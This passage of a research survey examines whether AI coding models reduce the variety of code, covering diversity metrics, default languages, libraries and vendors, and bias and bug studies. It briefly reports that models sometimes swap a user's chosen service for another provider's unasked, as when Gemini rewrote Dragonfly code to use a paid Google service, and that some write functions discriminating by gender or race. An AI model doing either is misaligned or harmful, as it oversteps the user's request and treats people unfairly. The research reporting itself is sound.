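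The Olmo 3 results only partly support this mechanism. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training with automatic rewards reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this loss to the model concentrating on the dominant correct strategy. Yet the same stage slightly increased Think's variety. Six other models that went straight from pretraining to automatic rewards kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. On the three code tasks, one of these models, which was trained on code, kept 90%, while another with more general rewards kept 100%.

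A later version, trained longer on code, fits the theory especially poorly. It succeeded on 66.5% of its attempts at HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with 1.6% for the base model. The structural variety of correct programs was almost the same, at 0.58 compared with 0.59 for the base model. A strong narrowing effect would have reduced variety more, although the base model solved so few problems that its variety figure is uncertain.

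### Counting only programs that work

The base model's 1.6% points to a problem with most of the figures so far, because a model can score highly for variety by failing in many different ways. On HumanEval, the base model's variety of meaning was 0.41 across all its programs but only 0.12 across the correct ones, compared with 0.09 for the correct programs of the finished Instruct model. Most of the apparent loss of variety on HumanEval therefore came from having fewer incorrect programs. On MBPP, another set of short problems, variety among the correct programs did fall, from 0.20 to 0.06.

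Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, designed a measure to address this objection. They took 108 programming-competition problems and removed the goal from each, leaving a description of the input, an example and the first line of a function. The model could write any function that handled such input. They sampled 32 programs per task and ran them on test inputs. A program counted as valid if it ran without error and returned something every time, and two programs counted as the same if they returned identical results on every test. The score is the number of different valid programs divided by 32.

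Tuned models scored higher than base models on this measure, by about 1.3 standard deviations on average across the Llama and Tulu families, and models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than models trained only on examples. The result was the same for stories, where a language model judged quality and similarity. But the tuned models' programs were more alike in wording and structure. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than models trained on examples.

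A hypothetical example shows how these findings are consistent. Suppose a base model and a tuned model each write 32 programs. Eight of the base model's programs run, and each behaves differently. Thirty of the tuned model's programs run, and they show 15 different behaviours. The tuned model produces more different behaviours in total, but half as many per program that runs.

Which conclusion applies depends on the purpose. The tuned model is better for someone who wants a pool of different working programs. For the claim that models make the world's code more alike, the comparison among valid programs seems more relevant, because people mostly keep code that runs. Structure and wording also matter for that claim, because many conventions affect how code looks, not what it does.

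The test for a "valid" program is also weak. A sign-up form that rejects everyone without a surname would pass, because it runs without error. In an earlier version of the work, *Does Instruction Tuning Reduce Diversity?*, Shypula and colleagues found that measures which turn programs into lists of numbers correlate poorly with differences in what the programs do. The main measure in the Olmo 3 study is of this type, so the study's figures for code deserve less trust than its figures for prose. A base model is also only a stand-in for the people who wrote its training text.

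## How varied are the programs that models write?

Programming contests let researchers compare models' programs directly with people's, instead of using a base model as a substitute for the human programs. Websites such as Codeforces and AtCoder post problems, many people submit programs for each one, and software runs every program on the same tests. Many accepted programs are public, so they are probably also in the training text. A researcher can give a model the same problem many times, keep the programs that pass, and check whether they differ from one another as much as the human ones do, though the result depends heavily on what counts as a difference.

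### Wording, structure and algorithm

Two programs that put a list of names in alphabetical order can differ in wording, structure or algorithm. The wording differs if one calls the list `names` and the other calls it `items`. The structure differs if one uses a loop and the other uses a function that calls itself. The algorithm differs if they reach the result by different steps. For example, bubble sort keeps swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, while insertion sort takes one name at a time and moves it to its place among the names already sorted. Both produce the same list, so checking the output doesn't reveal which algorithm a program uses.

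The simplest measures of similarity count the words and symbols that two programs share, so renaming a few variables can make matching programs look different. *Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two programs that find the largest value in a mixed list and differ only in their variable names. Their word overlap is 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. JPlag, a tool that universities use to detect plagiarism in programming exercises, largely ignores names, layout and comments, and gives the pair 1.00.

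But structural measures like JPlag can miss a change of algorithm. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, compare two route planners that differ in a single function. One always chooses the nearest remaining city, and the other chooses the farthest. Their syntax trees, which record how the parts of a program nest inside one another, have a similarity of 1.0.

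Zhang and Lu built a small set of program pairs to test which measures detect a change of algorithm. A good measure would give a high score in the first column below and low scores in the other two.

| What the measure compares | Same algorithm, different text | Different algorithm, similar text | Different algorithm, different text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sequences (BLEU) | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
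| Syntax trees | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Lists of numbers from a model (Jina) | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Final results | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Intermediate steps (BehaveSim) | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

Only BehaveSim, which Zhang and Lu designed themselves, gets the order right. It runs both programs and compares the partial answers they produce along the way, so it works only for algorithms that produce them. To cover all kinds of problems, researchers usually train a model to represent programs as lists of numbers, or ask a language model whether two programs use the same algorithm.

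### The Vendi score

A similarity measure compares two programs at a time, and the Vendi score turns these comparisons into one figure for a whole set. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took the idea from ecology, where a wood with ten equally common species counts as more varied than one where nearly every tree is an oak. The calculation starts from a square table with a row and a column for each of the *n* programs, and the similarity of each pair in the matching cell. Dividing every cell by *n* gives a table with *n* eigenvalues, numbers that add up to 1 and show how evenly the programs spread over independent kinds of difference. If λ stands for an eigenvalue, the score is

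exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

For two programs with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. Identical programs have eigenvalues of 1 and 0, which give a score of 1. Programs with nothing in common have eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.5, which give a score of 2. A similarity of 0.5 produces eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, and a score of about 1.75.

Rare programs add little to the score. If nine programs out of ten are identical and the tenth has nothing in common with them, the score is 1.38, although the set contains two different programs. The score cannot exceed the number of programs. It also depends on the similarity measure, so the same set scores higher if the measure counts differences in wording.

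### Plagiarism scores and counts of algorithms

In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) name and formally define "generative monoculture", in which a model's output varies less than its sources. They choose a property, such as the algorithm in a program or the opinion in a review, and compare how much it varies in human work and in a model's output for the same task. In the earlier sign-up form example, generative monoculture corresponds to amplification, where *q* is greater than *p*.

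One study compared 20 correct human programs for each of 100 easy Codeforces problems with at least 20 correct programs per problem from GPT-4 and from Claude 3 Sonnet. A plagiarism detector gave the human programs a similarity of zero on every problem and the models' programs very high scores. When GPT-3.5 listed the algorithms in each program, the models' lists also overlapped more than the human ones. But the models' programs were correct more than twice as often as the average human submission, ran faster and used less memory, so some of the variety missing from the models' programs was slow code.

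The plagiarism result is less dramatic than it looks, because one model names variables and lays out code in roughly the same way each time, while twenty people would each do it differently, even when the algorithm is the same.

The book reviews are easier to interpret. Wu and colleagues took 742 books with ten human reviews each, had models review the same books, and used a classifier to label each review as positive or negative. The table gives the share of books whose reviews averaged above 0.95, where 1 means every review was positive.

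| Who wrote the reviews | Books with almost only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| People on Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, the same model trained on examples | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, trained on human preferences | 82.1% |

The base model's figure is close to the human one and the post-trained models' figures are not, which fits the account of pretraining and post-training in the previous section. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached 100% with the same plain request. Asking Llama 2 Chat to write as a particular person lowered its figure from 82.1% to 58.1%. Wu and colleagues presumed that the human reviews and programs were in the training text, but they couldn't check because the developers do not publish it.

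*How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?* (Lee, Chon and colleagues, 2025) estimates the number of different algorithms in a set of correct programs. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, is used to compare two programs at a time and judge whether they use the same logic. The software picks a program, groups every match with it, and repeats this with the remaining programs until all are grouped. The number of groups is the estimate. On AtCoder's introductory problems, 25 correct human programs contained about three algorithms, and 25 correct programs from a model contained about two.

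Lee and colleagues also calculated an effective number of algorithms, which is the Vendi score with every similarity set to 0 or 1. People scored 2.08 on the introductory AtCoder problems. GPT-4o scored 1.22, the lowest of the models tested, although it solved the most problems. Combining programs from GPT-4o and two open models hardly increased the effective number on these problems, but on Codeforces problems it increased it from 1.72 for the best single model to 1.92.

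With numbers this small, the judge's mistakes matter. One problem asks how many three-digit passwords are possible with digits from 1 to *N*. One program calculates *N*³, and another lists every password and counts them. Llama classified these as the same logic, but the human reviewers classified them as different. The reviewers also disagreed with one another. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.58 for moderately different programs to 0.25 for very different ones. For example, they disagreed about whether two standard ways of exploring a network count as one algorithm or two.

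### DivAlgo

The largest comparison so far is *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026). It started with 11,690 contest problems and used only the programs in C++, the most common language in the collection. It then used similarity measures and language-model judges to look for two human programs for each problem that used different algorithms. This left 7,623 problems, of which 1,000 formed the test set.

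Researchers asked each of 24 models for 50 programs per test problem, using the same request each time and a temperature of 0.8, and kept the programs that passed the tests. To measure similarity, they used the judges' ratings to train a model that represents each program as a list of numbers, with lists further apart when the programs use different algorithms. They then calculated a Vendi score, which measures variety, for each problem and averaged the scores.

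The human programs scored 14.27 for variety, and the most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84, which is 34% of the human score. Jangra and Muresan report about 31%, which matches their results for equal sample sizes. The first two scores came from about 27 human programs per problem and about 43 correct ones from Gemini, and larger sets tend to score higher. With about 25 programs from each, on the problems that Gemini had solved at least twice, Gemini scored 4.18 and the human programs scored 13.29, which gives 31%.

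The percentage changes a lot with the number of programs compared. The weakest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, reached 85% of the human score, but only on the 49 problems it could solve at least twice, where the comparison used about eight programs each from the model and from people. Eight programs cannot score above 8, which limits how far the human score can exceed the model's. The 31% therefore compares one model with people at around 25 programs, and would probably fall with larger samples.

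At equal sample sizes, the pooled programs of all 24 models scored 6.69 for variety, compared with 4.32 for the best single model. Different models therefore add some variety, but their pooled score is less than half the human score. The pooled score is more relevant to the claim that models make the world's code more alike, because programmers don't all use the same model.

Jangra and Muresan also checked whether the models favoured the same approaches as people. For each problem, they measured the share of human programs and the share of model programs that resembled each of the two human solutions they had picked out. The shares rose together, with a correlation of 0.695 out of a maximum of 1. This correlation doesn't distinguish inheritance from amplification, because a model that copied the human shares exactly would have a correlation of 1, and a model that always took the more popular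 approach could also have a high one. The evidence for amplification is the low variety of the models' programs. Some of the agreement may also have nothing to do with imitation, since an approach may be popular because it is the simplest one that works.

### How much of the gap is style?

The trained measure still responds to wording, so a score of 14.27 does not mean that people found fourteen algorithms. On Zhang and Lu's pairs, the measure gave an average similarity of 0.87 to programs with the same algorithm but different text. If 25 programs shared a single algorithm and every pair had that similarity, their Vendi score would be about 2.2 instead of 1. The measure gave 0.93 to pairs that differed in their steps but had similar text, and 0.65 to pairs that differed in both algorithm and text.

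The human programs came from many people, while each model's programs came from one model, so this sensitivity favours the human side. It may help explain why Lee and colleagues found that models used about two thirds as many algorithms as people on easy problems, while Jangra and Muresan found that models had one third of the human variety. The two studies used different problems and models, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable. I trust the finding that models' programs vary less than people's much more than I trust either ratio.

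Another source of doubt is that Jangra and Muresan tested their measure against the majority verdict of six large commercial models. Given one pair of programs that the models judged different and one that they judged alike, the measure ranks the two pairs as the models did about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. No panel of people has checked the models' verdicts on these programs, and the low agreement among reviewers in the study by Lee and colleagues suggests that such a panel would have trouble agreeing.

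The way Jangra and Muresan chose problems and programs probably affected the scores too. They looked for problems with two different human solutions, which favoured problems that people solve in varied ways. After they removed duplicates and problems with fewer than 20 correct C++ programs, the remaining problems had an average of 176 such programs each, but the human pool has only about 27 per problem. One stage of the selection picked programs that were very different from each other. If the pool came from that stage instead of a random draw, the human score is too high.

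Comparing one model with a crowd of programmers is fair when thousands of programmers stop writing their own solutions and take a model's answer. But the comparison is weak evidence of whether a model is less inventive than a person, because a single programmer who solved the same problem 25 times would probably repeat herself too.

Twenty-two of the 24 models are open models with at most 34 billion parameters, and the other two are from Google's lighter Flash line. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 served as judges but did not write programs for the comparison. How varied their programs would have been is hard to predict, because variety did not rise steadily with ability. Among four Gemma 4 models, the largest scored 4.75 for variety and the smallest 4.64, while the two mid-sized models scored 4.13 and 3.96.

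Contest problems also differ from most programming work because they are short and exactly specified, and nobody has to maintain the solutions. Writing a sign-up form involves few choices of algorithm but many choices that contests leave out, such as which facts to ask for. Contest entrants write as individuals, so these results are evidence about whether models narrow the range of what people wrote, but almost no evidence about whether organisations' habits are the cause.

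### Asking for something different

A user who wants more variety can raise the temperature or change the request. Jangra and Muresan tried several methods on three of the open models, and the table gives the Vendi scores for the strongest and the weakest of them. Verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues' prompting method, here means asking for five solutions in one answer. The iterative method involves showing the model its earlier solutions and asking for a fundamentally different one.

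| Method | Gemma 4 31B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.2 | 3.83 | 1.89 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 4.75 | 3.33 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 5.31 | 3.85 |
| Verbalized sampling | 8.88 | 3.71 |
| Iterative method | 10.97 | 4.31 |
| Human programs for the same problems | about 14.2 | about 13.0 |

Temperature has a modest effect, and Phi-4 solved fewer problems at a temperature of 1.2. The iterative method more than doubled Gemma's score and barely reduced its success rate. On the 412 problems with at least 25 correct programs each from Gemma and from humans, it brought Gemma to 70.5% of the human score at equal sample size. Gemma could therefore write many alternative solutions that it rarely produced without the method. Phi-4 gained much less, so the method seems to need a model that can solve the problem in more than one way.

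In a second test, Jangra and Muresan looked for particular algorithms instead of overall variety. For each problem, they took ten programs from each source and checked whether these covered both of the human solutions selected for it. Where the two solutions differed in general strategy, Gemma covered both on 28% of problems with ordinary requests and 61% with the iterative method, while ten programs by other people covered both on 70%. Where the solutions differed only in how they stored their data, the figures were 10%, 23% and 80%. The iterative method requests a fundamentally different approach, which may be why it finds so few of these smaller differences.

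Asking a model to use a different strategy often did not work. Jangra and Muresan identified each model's usual strategy for a problem, then asked for either that strategy or the other one, which at least one person had used to solve the problem. Requesting the usual strategy raised the share of programs that matched it from 91.5% to 93.8%. Requesting the other strategy raised its share from 15.4% to 34.7%, so about two thirds of the programs still did not match the request. Some of these mismatches may be labelling errors, since a language model assigned the labels.

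### Is there one fixed default?

All these experiments gave a model the same request repeatedly. In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) kept the task the same but changed the text around it. They ran 46,535 trials with 15 model configurations on 11 tasks that each have several correct algorithms. The added text, which they call a cue, was sometimes relevant, such as a note that memory was scarce, and sometimes irrelevant, such as a team name, a colour theme or a random project number.

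Relevant cues had a large effect. One task was to list the contents of a tree, a branching data structure. A function that calls itself is the most readable way to do this, but it uses extra memory. 89% of the programs used such a function when given a note requesting readable code, but none did when the note was about scarce memory. Both versions passed the tests equally often. This looks like good judgement, because the note gave a reason for the choice.

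Other cues changed the choice in ways a user might not want. When the task was to write a program that evaluates arithmetic expressions, 70% of programs used Python's `eval` function if the request mentioned a prototype, 14% if it had no cue, and 6% if it mentioned an interview. `eval` runs any text it receives as code, so it is dangerous if strangers can supply the text. Requests from a user posing as an academic led both Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 to try an advanced method for calculating Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Claude's programs passed, but all five of GPT-5's failed.

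The result for irrelevant cues has attracted more attention than it deserves.

Narula and colleagues compared the cues within each group, such as the different team names and colours, and recorded the largest difference in any algorithm's share. For irrelevant cues, this difference averaged 26 percentage points and exceeded 15 points in 48% of cases. But the median was zero, so in at least half of the cases a new team name or project number changed nothing. Each cue had only five runs, so a single stray run makes a difference of 20 points, and because they took the largest difference among nine or ten cues, a stray run is likely to affect the result. Even at temperature 0, about one in six sets of identical requests produced more than one algorithm. Narula and colleagues repeated some tests with 20 runs each, but only for relevant cues and for requests without a cue. Irrelevant text may well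 affect the choice of algorithm, but this experiment can't separate much of the effect from chance.

A model's default can be firm. When Narula and colleagues repeated two tasks without any cue, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o each chose the same algorithm in all 20 runs of each task. With a note about memory, both models switched to a different algorithm on the tree task, again in all 20 runs. A default is therefore better understood as a rule that links each kind of request to a choice than as a single fixed answer. Two programmers who describe their projects differently may receive different algorithms, even if each sees no variety in their own results.

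This means 50 answers to one request could understate the variety a model produces across all its users. But context does not always add variety. For the Fibonacci task, 35% of programs used the most common efficient method when the request had no cue, compared with 68% to 84% when it contained a meaningless identifier.

Naming the algorithm worked far better here than in DivAlgo. In 118 of 120 trials the program used the requested algorithm, allowing for synonyms, and all 120 programs passed. The tasks here were textbook problems with well-known algorithms, whereas DivAlgo asked for combinations of techniques on harder problems. A programmer who knows the name of a standard method can probably get it by asking, but this doesn't help someone who doesn't know there is a choice.

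A line of existing code was the cue most like everyday work. When the request for Fibonacci numbers included an import of `functools`, a standard Python library with a tool for storing earlier results, the share of programs that stored results this way rose from 17% to 83%. Coding agents read a company's files before they write anything, so they see many lines like this. A company's habits could therefore enter new code even if the model never saw that company's code in training.

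## What do models assume when a request leaves the choice open?

Requests also leave out bigger decisions than the choice of algorithm. Someone who asks for a web shop rarely mentions the programming language, the libraries (packages of ready-made code), the company that will host the shop, or how its customers write their names and dates. The model has to fill in each of these to write the program.

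Like the name boxes on the sign-up form, such a default may come from the training text, from post-training or from sound judgement. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, may also favour it. The claim about organisations holds only if the default comes from training text that organisations wrote.

### Languages and libraries

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, asked eight models to write the initial code for five projects in which speed or control over memory matters. Each model answered each request 100 times. Python, which is easy to read but slow to run, was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and JavaScript in eight. No model ever used Rust, a language built for fast programs that handle memory safely. Even for a trading platform that had to react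 with very little delay, seven of the eight models used Python most often. The models also used Python for 90% to 97% of ordinary benchmark tasks that named no language.

When Twist and colleagues asked the models to rank the best languages for each project, the top recommendation matched the language the models had used most in only seven of the 40 combinations. So the models had the information but usually didn't act on it, much as GPT-4o could write down probabilities that its own choices didn't follow. Perhaps models draw on different kinds of text for advice and for code, since articles that compare languages recommend C++ for trading while sample programs are often in Python. They may also choose Python because a single chat answer can only sketch a trading platform, and Python is a sensible language for a sketch.

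Public code alone probably doesn't explain the models' preference for Python. Python first had the most contributors on GitHub only in 2024, so an even sample of GitHub should have produced more mixed output. Twist and colleagues suspect that AI developers select extra Python for training or encourage it in post-training, and they point out that many benchmarks use Python. They did not test these explanations. If they are right, the preference reflects the habits of a few AI companies more than those of the many firms that publish code.

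Picking Python may also reflect good judgement, because models succeed much more often with mainstream languages and frameworks than with niche ones, according to *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025). The best choice of language can change, however. All eight models in the Twist study date from 2024 or earlier, and *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) describes Rust as a very good language for coding agents because its extensive automatic checks show the agent what is wrong. But the people who started the GitHub projects in the 2026 study may have chosen the language themselves.

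Twist and colleagues tested which libraries models choose, using 525 Python tasks whose descriptions didn't name the library in the reference solution. NumPy, a numerical library, appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution doesn't use it. The request told the models to use an external library, which encourages unnecessary ones, but the models showed similar preferences with other wordings.

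Their evidence that models use too few libraries is much weaker. Each model used between 32 and 39 libraries across all the tasks, and the reference solutions to the same tasks used a similar number, 34. Both are a small fraction of the roughly 7,000 Python libraries with more than 100,000 downloads.

Comparisons between rival libraries are more informative. Flask, a web framework from 2010, appeared in 88% of the responses to a request for a web server, and the newer, fast-growing FastAPI in 9%. For calculations, the models used pandas (2010) in 58% of tasks and its younger rival Polars in none. The models seem to prefer older libraries in these cases, but not in every case. To spread work over several computers, they mostly chose Dask, from 2015, and almost never Celery, which is six years older and has more stars (bookmarks) on GitHub.

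### Cloud services and vendors

In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to write programs in 30 areas, such as speech recognition and cloud hosting, that each have at least five suitable providers. They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when a model uses every provider equally and approaches 1 when it uses only one. The median was 0.80. In speech recognition, DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service in 98.6% of its responses.

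Google was the most common provider overall, partly because it has services in 28 of the 30 areas, compared with 20 for Amazon and 18 for Microsoft. In the 15 areas that all three cover, most of the models preferred Amazon. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash preferred Google, but so did Meta's Llama 3.1. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) describes the question in its title as still open after this earlier work and introduces a benchmark to test it.

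Microsoft's Azure has 23% of the cloud market, but only 2% of the generated cloud-hosting programs used it. Amazon has 32% of the market and appeared in over 30% of the programs. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues conclude that market share alone doesn't explain the models' preference, and that data selection or training must also shape it. But market share is a poor guide to how often a provider appears in training text. If many of Azure's customers are large companies that keep their code private, Azure will be rare in public code even if it sells well. The models would then have inherited the habits of people who publish code, but not those of a large group of organisations.

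The researchers also gave the models programs that already used a service, and asked them to fix, translate or extend the code. In 2% of about 571,000 responses, the model replaced the service with another provider's. The researchers got the idea for the study when one of them asked Gemini to debug a program built on Dragonfly, a free tool for working with speech, and Gemini rewrote it to use a paid Google service. Replacements were most frequent in debugging and in translation from Python to Java. Some of the replacements in translation may have happened because the original service had a Python library but no Java one.

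On a smaller set of requests, chosen partly because they had triggered replacements before, telling the model to keep the service cut the average replacement rate from about 30% to 10%.

### What agents choose inside a real project

A coding agent working on an existing project finds most of these choices already made. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that five coding agents proposed to 1,832 public projects. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, about a hundred times as many as any model used in the earlier experiment.

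Twist and Zhang see this variety as a sign that agents choose more broadly than models in a chat window. But most of it presumably came from differences between the projects, since the 1,832 projects have very different needs and only 1.3% of the changes added a library to the project's list of requirements.

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, came closer to measuring an agent's own preferences. They sent Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 2,430 open-ended requests inside real projects without naming any tool. The most common answer was to write the feature from scratch, which happened in 12 of the 20 categories. When asked for feature flags, which switch parts of a program on for some users, the agent built a small system instead of recommending the commercial service LaunchDarkly. This is company research, not a scholarly paper, and the count favours custom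 code because it can appear in any category, while a tool belongs to just one. Still, the model seems unlikely to have learned this default from vendors' text, since vendors write to recommend their products.

The best evidence on current agents comes from *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which four agents, two based on Claude models and two on OpenAI's, added a feature to a small task manager. The work involved six choices, and the tests accepted either of two answers for each. For example, the program could return a task's identifier as a number or as text, and it could report a missing task in either of two standard ways.

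With no earlier code to follow, all four agents, from two companies, favoured the same answer for each of the six choices. Some of this agreement can be explained without their training text. For example, the task manager's database already stored the identifier as a number, so the shortest program returned a number.

Zhu and colleagues then rewrote the existing code so that it always did the opposite, and the agents followed it in 359 of 360 runs. The instructions had told them to follow the project's conventions, which explains part of this result. In a more revealing test, the three files that handled tasks used one answer and the three that handled projects used the other, and the new task feature matched the task files 96% of the time. In four public projects, agents also handled errors the same way as the nearby code in all 945 working programs that the researchers could classify.

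This experiment changes the text that a model reads and checks whether its code changes. The claim about training text has not been tested this way. The experiment also confirms, for whole projects, that agents pick up a company's habits from its files, as a single `functools` line had suggested. If a company's site already has two required name boxes, an agent will probably put two more in every form it adds.

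### Assumptions about the people who use the program

None of these studies counted how often models require a surname. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026) tests related assumptions with 300 tasks in ten languages other than English. Native speakers wrote most of them, based on problems they had met at work. Each task depends on something that a local programmer takes for granted and the request doesn't spell out, such as a calendar or a sorting order. One task is to fit Japanese text into a display 40 columns wide. Some Japanese names contain an invisible marker that selects a particular form of a character. Python's usual way of measuring length counts the marker as a column, so a program that uses this method will misjudge the width of those lines.

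The best of six models, GPT-5.5, passed 63.1% of the time. When the top three models received the requests in English, their scores changed by at most seven percentage points in the three languages tested, so understanding the request was not the main obstacle. Kim and colleagues argue that the usual coding benchmarks build in the conventions of English-speaking developers. If so, an AI company that relies on those benchmarks would be unlikely to notice these failures.

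But a failed task doesn't show that the model imposed an English convention. Kim and colleagues selected task writers for their ability to challenge models and report no scores for human programmers, so the tasks may simply be hard. A shortage of training text doesn't fully explain the failures either. German is plentiful on the web, yet German and Hindi were the two worst languages for each of the three leading models.

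Defaults can also depend on the subject. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) found that, in prose answers, models gave financial figures in US dollars 80% of the time on average. Yet they gave distances in Germany, Japan, Russia and China only in metric units. The models seem to have learned the usual units for each subject rather than a general preference for American ones, since people often write about international finance in dollars but hardly anyone gives German distances in miles.

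### Decisions that use race, sex or age

Most research on social assumptions in generated code concerns programs that make decisions about people. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, none released after early 2024. The models completed functions such as one that decides whether a person is suitable for journalism. Test software then ran each function on people who differed in only one attribute, such as gender or religion. Depending on the model, between 28% and 61% of the functions that ran treated such people differently. One function accepted anyone with a journalism degree unless they were transgender.

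The request partly invited this, because it listed the person's gender and religion next to their degree and asked for a condition that used the necessary attributes. The bias also differed between models. On race, GPT-3.5 tended to favour Black people, Google's codechat-bison white people, and CodeLlama Asian people. If the models had all simply inherited one prejudice from the same public text, they would presumably favour the same group.

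Temperature had opposite effects on two of these models. Lowering it from 1 to 0.2 raised CodeLlama's share of biased programs from 29% to 65%, but cut codechat-bison's from 40% to 19%. A low temperature favours a model's most likely outputs, so biased code was CodeLlama's usual output but more of an occasional one for codechat-bison.

More recent models do not look clearly better. *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (Bui, Heilmann and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models and GPT-5 Mini on tasks such as predicting whether someone will repay a loan. When asked for explicit rules, the models wrote programs that used a given sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, about 59% of the time. When asked for a program that learns its own rules from past records, they included it about 88% of the time. The models could leave out irrelevant attributes. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, kept only 11%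 of those, such as a favourite colour, but 89% of the sensitive ones. Including a sensitive attribute creates a risk of unfair predictions but does not prove that they occur.

This default may come from student exercises rather than from companies' software. US law has barred lenders from discriminating by race or sex since the 1970s, so a bank's own credit program would presumably leave both out. Students often practise on public datasets of this kind, and a beginner's exercise typically keeps every column that might improve the prediction. The generated programs resemble these exercises more than the bank's software, but nobody has checked this explanation against the training text.

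*How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning before writing code lowered the average share of biased programs from 64% to 40% across nine fairly small open models. However, the four models whose bias fell most were also the four whose code quality fell most. Llama 2 13B's share of biased programs fell from 80% to 18%, while its quality score fell from 0.80 to 0.27. The software that detects bias looks for rules that add or subtract points for a group, so it counts a program too broken to contain any rules as unbiased. Part of the improvement may therefore be an artefact. Rabbi and colleagues had found that asking models to think step by step and consider fairness made two of the four they tested worse.

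None of these three studies tested a leading model of late 2026, so they are weak evidence about what a paying user gets today.

### Has anyone traced a default to company text?

None of these studies traces a default to text that companies wrote. The models' developers don't publish their training text, so Twist and colleagues compared the models' choices with the popularity of programming languages, and Zhang, Zhai and colleagues compared them with market reports.

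A model's preference for a provider is the most promising place to look for assumptions inherited from companies, since vendors write documentation and sample programs for a commercial purpose. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues suggest that Google may have included good examples of its own services in Gemini's training data, deliberately or not. To test whether such text affects a model's choices, a researcher could train two copies of a small model, one with a vendor's documentation and one without, and compare the services they pick.

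### One request and its specification

Suppose the manager of a small clinic asks a coding agent to "write a booking page for my clinic". The table lists some choices this request leaves open, with a plausible default for each and a specification line that would settle it.

| Open choice | Plausible default | Line in the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework | Python with Flask | Use the language and framework of our existing site. |
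| Outside services | A well-known provider | Do not add any service that we would have to pay for. |
| Names | First name and surname, both required | Use one field for the full name, and accept a single word. |
| Dates | Numbers only, such as 03/04/2027 | Write the month as a word. |
| Who gets the earliest appointment | A score that includes age or insurance | Use only the urgency that the nurse has recorded. |

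The last default is plausible. Programs that rank patients for treatment had the highest bias rates in the study by Sun and colleagues, and insurance status was one of the attributes tested.

Written rules of this kind work well if they say that they take priority. Zhu and colleagues tested two agents in a project where all the existing code conflicted with the new request. The agents complied and produced working code in 59 of 60 runs with a written rule, in 38 with only a code example, and in none without guidance. In four public projects, adding a rule to the instruction file, which the agent loads automatically, raised successes from 0 to 117 out of 120.

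Bui and colleagues found that general instructions to write unbiased code did little, so the last line in the table names the one fact that may decide the order. The clinic can test that line by booking for two patients who differ only in age and comparing the appointments they get. It can test the third line by booking for a patient who has only one name. But the manager can only write lines for choices she has noticed. If it hasn't occurred to her that some patients share an email address with a relative, the agent will decide whether two people can book with the same address.

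## Does generated code repeat the mistakes in the code it learned from?

Bugs are better evidence of inheritance than default choices are. A model might pick Flask because it suits the request, but good judgement can't explain why a model repeats a bug found in public code, such as one that charges the wrong customer. Either the model learned the bug from its training text, or the task is easy for both people and models to get wrong in the same way.

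### Known bugs

Much of the evidence comes from bugs that programmers made and later fixed. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) took 16,899 one-line bugs from public Java projects. They gave models the code above each bug and checked whether the continuation matched the bug or the fix. The largest version of Codex, an early OpenAI code model, wrote the bug 4,452 times and the fix 2,267 times. Its other completions matched neither, and most of those in a hand-checked sample were wrong.

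The bugs that Codex repeated had lasted a median of 265 commits (saved sets of changes), compared with 106 for the bugs where it wrote the fix. A bug that lasts longer has more chances to get into the training text, so Codex may have copied the bugs it repeated. But a subtle bug would also last longer, and a model could easily make the same mistake without having seen it.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, tested seven models, the newest of them GPT-4o, on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection of bugs in Java projects. They classed each line the models wrote as buggy or correct, depending on whether it looked more like the original bug or the published fix. For GPT-4o, 83% of the buggy lines were identical to the original bug, and 85% of the correct lines were identical to the fix. GPT-4o had probably memorised much of this well-known collection. For the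 other models, between 15% and 51% of the buggy lines were exact copies.

Neither study could check the training text. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) could, because the five fairly small models they used were trained on The Stack v2, an open collection of public code. They searched that collection for the bugs that Jesse and colleagues had used, and for the fixes. In 67% of cases they found neither version, and where they found only one, it was more often the fix.

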